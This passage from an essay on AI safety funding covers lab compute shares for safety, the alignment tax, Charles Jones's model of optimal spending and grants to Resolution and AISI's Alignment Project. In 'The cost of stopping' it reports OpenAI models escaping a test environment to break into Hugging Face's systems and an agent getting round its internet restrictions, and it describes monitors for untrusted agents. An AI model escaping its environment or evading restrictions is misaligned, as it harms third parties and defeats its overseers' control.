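The same total may still be worth much less in a boom. If AI spending doubles every year and safety gets a fixed share, slightly more than half of all the safety money arrives in the final year. If the argument from time is right, the share should start high and fall, which is roughly the opposite of the third reading of OpenAI's promise.

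### What companies measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

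News reports interpret another figure, 12%, in two ways. Raj and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as safety's share of the compute for research that AI itself carried out, which would mean that Anthropic's AI agents used a larger share of their compute for safety than the company as a whole did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research on any subject, in which case it does not measure safety work.

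The 6% comes from one week, and Anthropic calls it a conservative estimate. It also leaves out salaries. Some safety research is mostly people thinking, so a company could double its safety staff and hardly change safety's share of its compute. The comparison with Bengio and Hinton's third is therefore loose, because their figure concerns whole budgets. Still, including salaries would have to raise safety's share more than fivefold to reach a third.

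The Indian Express puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. If all of that had gone to research, and if that week in July was typical, safety work would have used $537 million. The true figure must be well below this rough ceiling, since Anthropic also has to run its models for customers. Its draft prospectus for selling shares to the public omits what it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on that spending were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

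Outsiders can count publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. Safety's share of Anthropic's output fell so steadily that readers judging only by recent work might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. The decline may only mean that Anthropic's product side had started to publish more. Counting publications also gives a short blog post the same weight as an experiment that used thousands of chips, so it is a poor guide to spending.

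### What counts, and who checks

The share of AI spending that goes to safety depends heavily on what the company counts as safety. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on AI research, including $600 million on alignment and closely related work. If it counts only that work, it reports 6%. If it also counts the $1 billion it spends on human feedback, which makes its products both safer and more useful, and the $400 million it spends on computer security, it reports 20% without changing any of its research.

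Safety spending is hard to separate from other AI spending, as Anthropic's own systems show. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The monitor's compute could count as safety spending or as an ordinary cost of running agents that nobody fully trusts. The phrase "safety and ethical use" in the one-third proposal is broader still, and a company could meet much of the target with work on privacy or bias. Such work may be well worth doing, but it would do little to help anyone control a superintelligence.

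In 2024, it was harder than necessary to check how much compute OpenAI's superalignment team received. Only OpenAI's employees knew, and those who left had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and would change the paperwork. Still, the shortfall in compute became public mainly through people who feared for their jobs or their shares.

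Anthropic now plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They are to monitor figures like the ones it published, presumably including the 6%. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes the start of a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These four outside organisations assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Such an assessment would not have established how much compute Leike's team was owed, but it may be more useful than an audit of the budget, since a company could spend a third of its research money on safety and still have an unsafe model.

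### The alignment tax

A research budget does not cover the alignment tax, which is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in applying the research to make a system safe. The tax applies to every system a company builds, whereas the company pays for the research once, without knowing whether it will succeed.

Suppose researchers spend $2 billion and find an alignment method that adds 5% to the cost of training a $10 billion model. This extra cost, called the alignment tax, is $500 million per model. If another $1 billion of research cuts the tax to 1%, or $100 million, the savings cover that additional research by the third model. In a 2019 talk, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described a choice between reducing the tax and getting developers to pay it. Research reduces the tax, while laws and agreements between companies can get developers to pay it.

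Research spending and the alignment tax can move in opposite directions. A company that spends nothing on research may find that no aligned system is available at any price. One that spends a great deal may bring the tax close to zero, or below zero if the safer model also sells better. A rule about research budgets doesn't measure the tax, which is what competitors will mostly care about.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave a rare figure for something close to an alignment tax. Its new system for monitoring the riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. The figure is unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to research on aligning superintelligence. Monitoring is not that kind of research, and if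 the system covered a quarter of a company's compute, it would add only 5% to the total. Strictly speaking, monitoring makes it safer to work with a system that might not be aligned, rather than making the system aligned.

### The cost of stopping

OpenAI introduced the monitoring after some of its models escaped their environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Then, based on early results, OpenAI could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

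PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own standards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It announced a second, wider pause in September, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

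Little of what these pauses cost OpenAI would appear in a research budget. In August, OpenAI kept using its chips for smaller training runs and for testing its safeguards, so it mainly lost time. If a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a week (an invented figure), a two-week delay would cost $400 million in revenue, none of which would fund research. The delay is closer to an alignment tax than to research spending, although it gave OpenAI better security and monitoring, with no guarantee of a better-aligned model.

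Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, but its public prospectus, filed in October, showed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down to investors how much it would pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would join the slowdown that Amodei had called for only if the whole industry did. One would expect a company to set that condition if slowing down would put it at a disadvantage to competitors that did not.

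Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. At an illustrative $500,000 each, they are paid $75 million a year in total, and the company gives up the products they would have built. Security matters for AI risk because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. Reliability and privacy mostly protect customers. None of this is alignment research, so a company that counted these engineers towards a safety quota would raise its share without adding any alignment researchers.

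## What economists say it would be worth paying, 2025 and 2026

An AI company setting its own safety budget has little reason to count the lives of people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate what the United States as a whole should be willing to pay for AI safety. He first thought the question was too open-ended for standard economics, but the Covid-19 pandemic gave him a way to approach it.

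Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with a rough comparison to the pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so similar spending could be worthwhile. Jones did not want to dwell on the analogy, because the pandemic was short and nobody had shown that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had calculated that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of people.

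The second argument starts from the $10 million value of a statistical life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person. Economists derive such values from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Avoiding the 1% risk gives a person a better chance of living perhaps forty more years, so Jones spreads the $100,000 over the two decades in which the risk might arrive. That comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP per person, which he rounds to 5%.

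Both arguments leave out how much safety the money buys. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones (2026) called the second argument "correct intuition" but incomplete for this reason. His paper models how spending affects safety.

### How the model works

One person stands for the whole population. This person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption, *c*, and reducing the risk from AI, *x*. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of *T* years, and anyone who survives it enjoys a future worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

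u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, and β discounts the future by 1% a year. Whether to build AI is not part of the choice, because Jones assumes that somebody will build it. The best budget is the one at which another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival it could buy:

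u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the same condition becomes:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption. Jones thought it plausible that effectiveness was at least 0.01 and took the risk to be 1%, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. In a talk in July 2025, he used an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, and also got 1.8%. By August he had gone back to the first pair. Neither pair comes from data, and effectiveness could be below 0.01, since it depends on how much people already spend.

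For the full calculation Jones needed a formula for how the risk falls with spending. It is easiest to follow with *G* as the total spent, measured in years of GDP:

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

The starting risk is δ₀. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of it, and each full year's GDP spent removes a fraction ξ of what remains of that part. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

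The baseline period is ten years. A typical 40-year-old will then have thirty years left instead of forty, so Jones reduces the value of life to about 120 years of income after discounting. He also assumes that people mind each further cut in consumption more than the last, so that someone whose consumption halves values the next dollar four times as much. This assumption keeps the budget from absorbing most of the economy.

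### What the scenarios give

The next table shows the best budget in each of Jones's scenarios. Each changes one assumption and leaves the others at their baseline values.

| Scenario | Share of GDP, every year of the period | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
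| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |
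| Starting risk of 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Money can remove 10% of the risk | 0 | 1% |

More effective spending does not always justify a larger budget. If a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of half, the best budget falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is enough to do most of the job. If the money achieves very little, the best budget is zero. Jones's approximate test for zero is:

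ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay here means the value of removing all the removable risk, about 60% of a year's GDP in the baseline. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk, φ or ξ alone were cut to a fifth of its baseline value, the left side would fall below 1.

The selfish baseline counts only people already alive. Jones then adds one future generation as large as the present one, and values each of its lives at twice a 40-year-old's remaining life because a newborn has a whole life to lose. That triples the value of surviving and nearly doubles the budget, but the budget is large even without future people. The philosophers Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. They say the argument from the far future would justify extreme sacrifices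 by people alive today, so a democratic government cannot base its policy on it.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The starting risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2%, and the share of that risk that could be removed ranged from 0 to 100%.

| | Selfish baseline | One future generation counts | Starting risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
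| Average budget, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations with a budget of zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In the selfish baseline, fewer than 2% of the simulations give a modest budget, between zero and 1% of GDP. In the rest, spending either does enough good to justify a very large programme or is not worth starting.

Jones became more cautious as he revised the paper, although the main numbers stayed the same. In the January 2025 draft, he wrote that investing at least 1% of GDP "is optimal" in most scenarios. By March he had changed this to "can be justified" and added the table of remaining risks and a reminder that willingness to pay has to be multiplied by effectiveness. In the published chapter, he placed the danger in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade. He also began to mention a smaller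 sum in talks. In May 2026 he said that a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, was easy to justify.

### A mismatch in the units

The baseline budget would cost roughly four times the value of the risk it removes. Jones himself estimates that removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 40% of one year's GDP.

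The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of income, and his equation treats the two units as equal. A life therefore counts for ten times as much as he intended. If both are measured in single years of income, *T* drops out of the test for zero spending, which becomes ξ × willingness to pay < 1. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so the best budget is zero.

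With this correction, the case for spending depends on a higher risk. For a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten. The baseline budget of 15.8% of GDP now corresponds to a starting risk of 10%, and a budget of 8.3% to a risk of 5%. Spending 1% of GDP becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.6%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates for the coming decade can still defend a budget of several percent of GDP. At a risk of 1%, defending such a budget requires either more effective spending than Jones assumed or some concern for future generations.

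The correction would also lower the simulations' average of 8.1%. Jones was still citing that figure, rounded, in January 2026, when he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He may well be right about that even after the correction, because 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

### What the money is supposed to achieve

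The $310 billion is a willingness to pay for anything that reduces the risk, not only alignment research. Jones considers two dangers: people using AI to do harm, for instance by designing a virus, and a superintelligent AI escaping human control. Spending on vaccines would help with the first but do nothing for alignment. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, says that Jones does not suggest how to spend the money and that some would probably go to lawyers and diplomats negotiating treaties. In the pandemic, most of the 4% was lost output rather than spending on research. If the best way to lower the risk is to develop AI more slowly, much of the cost will again be lost output.

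Jones's figures for effectiveness are assumptions, even for mitigation as a whole. In his July 2025 slides, he listed the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. In August he asked which strategies would work, and the possibilities he gave were slower development, safety research and a focus on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research.

His baseline is pessimistic. It assumes that spending a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 25 basis points, which comes to $1.24 trillion per basis point. In the 2021 discussion among effective altruists, many people would have paid about $1 billion per basis point. They weren't estimating what risk reduction costs, but they did expect to find projects at that price.

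If such projects exist on a large scale, the sensible budget is much smaller than 1% of GDP. Suppose that every $100 billion halves the remaining removable risk, starting from 50 basis points. At Jones's valuation, removing one basis point is worth about $370 billion to the United States. The seventh $100 billion removes 0.4 basis points, worth about $145 billion, and the eighth removes 0.2, worth about $73 billion. Spending is therefore worthwhile only up to the seventh $100 billion, for a total of $700 billion over ten years, or about 0.2% of GDP a year. The country would have been willing to pay $18.6 trillion to remove all 50 basis points.

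Donors need a stricter test than governments do. Anti-malaria nets save a life for about $5,000, so $10 million spent on them would save about 2,000 people. A safety programme that only just passes the American government's test would be a poor use of charitable money, unless its benefits to the rest of the world and to future people are very large.

Jones handles the uncertainty by trying many values, and he acknowledges that spending is futile in some scenarios. This shows how much the budget depends on the values chosen, but not which values are realistic. By drawing ξ evenly from 0 to 0.99, he assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove about half of the removable risk on average, and a different range would give a different average budget. He also leaves out the possibility that spending makes the danger worse, which Karnofsky had worried about in 2012. A safety programme could do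 this by helping companies build more capable AI sooner.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached larger numbers by assuming that payment would remove the whole risk, so their figures measure only willingness to pay. They asked what fixed share of consumption a government that weighs everybody's welfare would give up every year, for ever, to replace a future with risky AI with one in which AI certainly turns out well. Even with 1% probabilities of bad outcomes, chosen to match the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, this government would pay at least 10% of consumption. It would accept an immediate, one-off risk of extinction only if that risk were below 0.28%.

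### What other extinction risks cost

Without evidence on AI, one can look at the cost of reducing extinction risk from other causes, as AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* does for asteroids and climate change. The table gives the cost per year from 2015 to 2100, then scales it to a one-basis-point reduction in risk over the whole period.

| Programme | Cost per year | Extinction risk removed by 2100 | Cost per year for one basis point |
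|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and deflecting asteroids | $250 million | 0.000043% | $58 billion |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | $1.2 to $3.1 trillion | 0.0088% | $1.3 to $3.5 trillion |
| Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet | $1 to $10 billion | 0.0088% | $1.1 to $11.4 billion |

The asteroid estimate starts from a report that put the cost of surveying the sky and testing a deflection at $250 million a year. AI Impacts assumed this work would be 50% effective against the largest objects, which arrive about once in 100 million years. The last column is hypothetical for asteroids, because they pose less than one basis point of extinction risk.

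The climate figures are less certain. A group of researchers had estimated a 0.01% chance that climate change would cause near-extinction within 200 years. AI Impacts assumed that cutting carbon dioxide from 700 to 500 parts per million would reduce that chance by the same proportion as the chance of 6°C of warming, which falls from 11% to 1.2%. Geoengineering looks cheap by comparison, but it carries its own risks.

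These are annual costs over 86 years, so a basis point costs between $95 billion and about $300 trillion in total. Jones's $1.24 trillion lies between the costs for geoengineering and asteroid defence, but this is weak support for his figure because the range is so wide and the programmes have so little in common with AI safety. Governments also cut emissions and track asteroids mainly to prevent smaller disasters, so attributing the whole cost to preventing extinction overstates the price. AI Impacts priced complete programmes, whereas the first dollars spent on a neglected problem usually do more good than the average dollar. Some protection, such as nuclear disarmament, saves money.

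Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, turned the asteroid comparison round. She asked how highly the American government must value lives if it spends so little on protecting them. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, allowed $3 billion for the programme that grew up around NASA's 2022 test, in which a spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She guessed that the programme had halved a risk to the United States of 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years that is a reduction of 12 in a million, which would save 4,080 expected lives in a population of 340 million:

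$3 billion ÷ 4,080 ≈ $0.75 million per life

Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million. Chevalier's estimate is probably too low, because she treats an asteroid large enough to destroy a city as if it would kill the whole population. Counting only the larger objects, which threaten civilisation, raises her figure to about $1.2 million. That is still far below Jones's, even though most Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. If Jones used $0.75 million in his model, the baseline budget would be zero, even without correcting the units.

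A government's spending is poor evidence of what it ought to spend. Chevalier called the paper's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly, apparently "incontrovertible", but she questioned whether anybody would do it. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. They may also be unable to judge very small probabilities, which would make it even harder for them to tell whether a government is spending enough on AI, where the probability itself is in dispute.

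### Who would pay

Chevalier also questioned both of Jones's benchmarks. People who stayed at home in the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents an AI from killing everyone gets only a small part of the benefit. Other countries can leave the spending to the United States, and if the United States slows its own AI development, they may speed up theirs to take the profits.

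Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be safer if everyone slowed down. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, doubted that money was the issue. In *i think we will be ok*, he wrote that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI down drastically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. He was optimistic for the same reason, arguing that if people find a superintelligence so useful that they never threaten it, it has no need to kill them in self-defence. This removes only one motive, since an AI might also harm people in pursuit of some other goal, and Gans himself was worried about malicious people using AI before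 superintelligence arrives. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly objects that work like Jones's takes harm from a misaligned AI for granted and ignores its incentives to help. Either argument would lower the starting risk in Jones's model, where the best budget can fall to zero while the risk is still well above zero.

How much people would lose from a slowdown depends on what they expect AI to deliver. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10% a year. With one common assumption about how fast the value of extra consumption declines, the answer was 33%. With a faster decline, it was 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, people would accept a risk of about 25% even with the faster decline, because they might otherwise die of cancer or heart disease. Delay would therefore mean losing lives as well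 as income, and the 2025 model leaves out these losses by assuming that AI arrives anyway.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models who should give up computing power for safety research. Gan's example is a company that starts with 50% of its compute on making AI more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. It takes 18 months to build an AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received in that time, and the company uses that compute for safety, mostly early, the chance falls to 51%. If the chance is 25% to begin with, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these as results for one scenario based on other people's judgements of the risk, so, like Jones's figures, they don't measure how effective safety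 research is.

Taking the compute from capability research instead would delay the final AI and its benefits to customers. This delay matters most if the chips used for research can serve customers as soon as the research ends, in which case the compute for safety should come from customers' share from the start. If the chips would stand idle, customers lose little from the delay, and some of the compute should come from research too. In the baseline, the switch between these cases comes when customers would get 63.5% of the compute after completion.

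A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats the productivity of safety research as unknown, which is the gap in Jones's argument. Gan's later paper is also relevant to proposals such as spending a fixed third of research budgets on safety. Among the rules he tested, committing to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works led to little loss, unless the safety work also made AI more capable.

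## What alignment programmes cost in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 Resolution, a new non-profit that works on aligning superintelligence, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). It was more than twenty times the sum that the Future of Life Institute divided among 37 teams in 2015. An annual budget of 1% of American GDP would pay out $160 million about every four and a half hours.

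Only $108 million of the grant is firm. Resolution gets the other $52 million if its hiring goes well and it turns out to need the compute. Both conditions concern how much Resolution can spend, so it could meet them without learning anything about alignment. A condition based on its findings would be hard to write, though, because Resolution also wants to find evidence that alignment is hard, and a run of failures might provide it.

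Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave MIRI $500,000 after one of its officers had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda. Resolution was probably easier to judge, because its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, whereas few people outside MIRI understood MIRI's research. Coefficient Giving has also become less cautious about how much of a grantee's budget it covers. In 2017 it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's, but it is now Resolution's only funder, at least to start with.

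### The case for one large organisation

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. In their launch post, they said they wanted $100 million to $150 million at first, so they will get slightly more than they asked for if they meet the conditions.

The founders want good reasons to expect that a superintelligence will be safe before anyone trains it. They think AI companies mostly react to problems as they appear, using methods that work but with little idea of when those methods will stop working. They hope, for example, to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. The founders plan to prove similar results under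 simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

Their main argument for a large programme is that they don't know of any approach that is likely to succeed alone. They want to pursue several in one place because a partial success in one area may fill a gap in another. For example, some researchers hope to supervise advanced AI through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Theorists may show that the debaters' best strategy is a safe one, but that result is useless if training never leads the systems to that strategy. Researchers who study how networks learn might be able to tell whether it will.

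Separate groups could also combine their results, but more slowly. If superintelligence is three years away, two groups that exchange ideas every six months have six exchanges left, while colleagues who meet every week have about 150. This partly answers the argument that money cannot speed up research whose stages must come in order, since a funder can at least pay to shorten the gaps between stages.

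Security is another reason to form one large organisation. AI companies may refuse to share their most capable models with outsiders who cannot protect them, and good protection costs about the same for a small group as for a large one. If it cost $10 million, an organisation of 60 people would pay about $170,000 per person, while six organisations of ten would each pay $1 million per person. The founders add, "more crassly", that one large organisation is an easier target for donors.

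Some of the $160 million pays for things an AI company would have given them from the first day, such as models, security and chips. They stayed outside partly because they might need to raise the alarm, and partly because they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few ideas. They recognise that their own organisation could narrow in the same way, so they plan to give a handful of research directors a lot of freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire.

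The grant also pays for some research that would have happened anyway. If Resolution employs 50 people and 30 of them would otherwise have done equally good alignment work elsewhere, it adds only 20 researchers to the field, at two and a half times the cost per employee. The founders admit that they may be worsening a shortage of experienced researchers. They would reply that those 30 researchers will do better work together, which is plausible but untested.

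### What a year of work costs

Resolution's announcement gives no duration for the grant, so its annual cost depends on how long the money lasts. The founders planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after launch. Resolution had nearly 30 by August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. A job summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* puts the target at more than 60 within six months. The table uses an assumed average of 50 staff.

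| How long the money lasts | Cost per person per year, firm money only | Cost per person per year, whole grant |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | $1.08 million | $1.6 million |
| Three years | $720,000 | $1.07 million |
| Four years | $540,000 | $800,000 |

All of these exceed the $250,000 to $375,000 a year that another researcher would have cost MIRI in 2016. Higher pay explains part of the difference. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement for work on questions such as what honesty means for an AI, lists five salaries: $236,000, $346,000, $451,000, $670,000 and $930,000. Strong researchers usually start on one of the two lowest. The lowest is more than the combined pay of the four Singularity Institute staff whose salaries Karnofsky recorded in 2011. If prices have risen by half since then, the combined pay of those four would be slightly less than the second-lowest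 salary in today's money.

Other groups pay much less. Truthful AI, a non-profit also based in Berkeley, offered a research scientist $150,000 to $275,000, according to a listing from Effective Altruism. UC Berkeley (2026) advertised a one-year research post at its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence for $124,200 to $156,000. Resolution says it won't match the shares that AI companies offer, so it may recruit more easily from universities and other non-profits than from those companies. If the universities and non-profits respond by raising 200 researchers' salaries by $100,000 each, the field will spend another $20 million a year on the same people.

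Salaries still don't account for most of the larger figures. At an illustrative $500,000 a year per person, including overheads, 50 people would cost $25 million a year, or $75 million over three years, which is slightly less than half of the grant. The rest would go on compute, security, offices and a small budget for grants to other researchers. In Goertzel's 2010 estimate for his project, hardware and an office came to about a seventh of the total.

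Resolution wants compute for medium-sized experiments and for AI systems that do some of the reasoning. It does not plan any large training runs.

### Sixty projects for £27 million

AISI spread a much smaller sum over many more people. In July 2025, AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* introduced a fund of more than £15 million. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million per project, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helped pay for the fund. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new total at £27 million.

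That is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, and less than a quarter of Resolution's grant. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving made a single grant of about the same size to Redwood Research, which later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, compared with one in eight in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. If the whole £27 million goes to these projects, the average grant is £450,000 (about $600,000), three times the 2015 average. Individual projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

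The money goes to people who would probably not join a company in Berkeley. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The professors' universities presumably still pay their salaries, so the grants understate what the research costs. Karnofsky had hoped in 2013 that academics would take up the subject in this way.

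OpenAI gave £5.6 million, enough for about 12 projects of average size, and played no part in choosing the projects. It argued that its own researchers should concentrate on work that needs the newest models and a lot of compute, while outsiders explore ideas that would matter if today's methods stopped working. This is a good reason to fund outsiders, but the contribution was small for OpenAI, which spent about that much on research and development every five hours in the first half of 2025.

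AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* both said that applications for another round would open in summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Some of the people who had run the first round had left to found Resolution, and their departure may have made it harder to run another. Berger told Smith that government safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

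Funding the 41 shortlisted teams that got nothing would have cost about £18 million at the average grant. These teams had written full proposals with AISI's help, so they are better evidence of room for more funding than the total number of applicants, though the reviewers may have had good reasons to turn them down.

Which fund has the better plan depends on how people will solve alignment. If each of AISI's 60 projects had an independent 1% chance of solving the problem alone, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 45%. (The 1% is made up and surely far too high.) But if a solution needs five partial results that fit together, 60 teams in eight countries might find all five without anyone noticing that they fit. Resolution's founders are betting on the second possibility. They say they also support other groups, and the grant leaves them some money to do so.

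The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder and one of AISI's partners, also runs a narrower programme of its own called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* presents the programme's teams, which work on category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification (proving that a system meets a written specification) and how to fit the results into society. The programme could be extremely good value if proof is the right approach. If Yudkowsky was right that nobody knows which theorem to prove, much of the cost will be in writing the specification, and there is little experience on which to base an estimate of that cost.

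### What automation does to the arithmetic

Resolution's founders already want far more than $160 million. They planned from the start to raise at least ten times their first target, or at least $1 billion, if they could show that many automated investigations can run in parallel. By August they were advertising for an executive to help raise it. At $500,000 a year each, $1 billion would employ about 670 people for three years, but the founders had planned for 80 at most, so nearly all of the money would have to be spent on compute.

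They think automated research became practical recently. Coding agents have improved quickly since late 2025 and can now automate experiments, and AI systems have begun to settle open questions in mathematics. David Demitri Africa, a researcher who has written about hiring for alignment work, expects AI to do nearly all routine execution, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, within six to twelve months. He thinks funders should stop paying people mainly for that work and instead look for people who can build tools around it or organise large numbers of AI workers.

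An example with invented prices shows what this might do to a budget. Suppose that an AI system attempts a small piece of research for $200, that one attempt in ten is sound, and that a researcher who costs $250 an hour needs four hours to check each one. To get one sound result, a funder pays for ten attempts and ten checks:

(10 × $200) + (10 × $1,000) = $12,000

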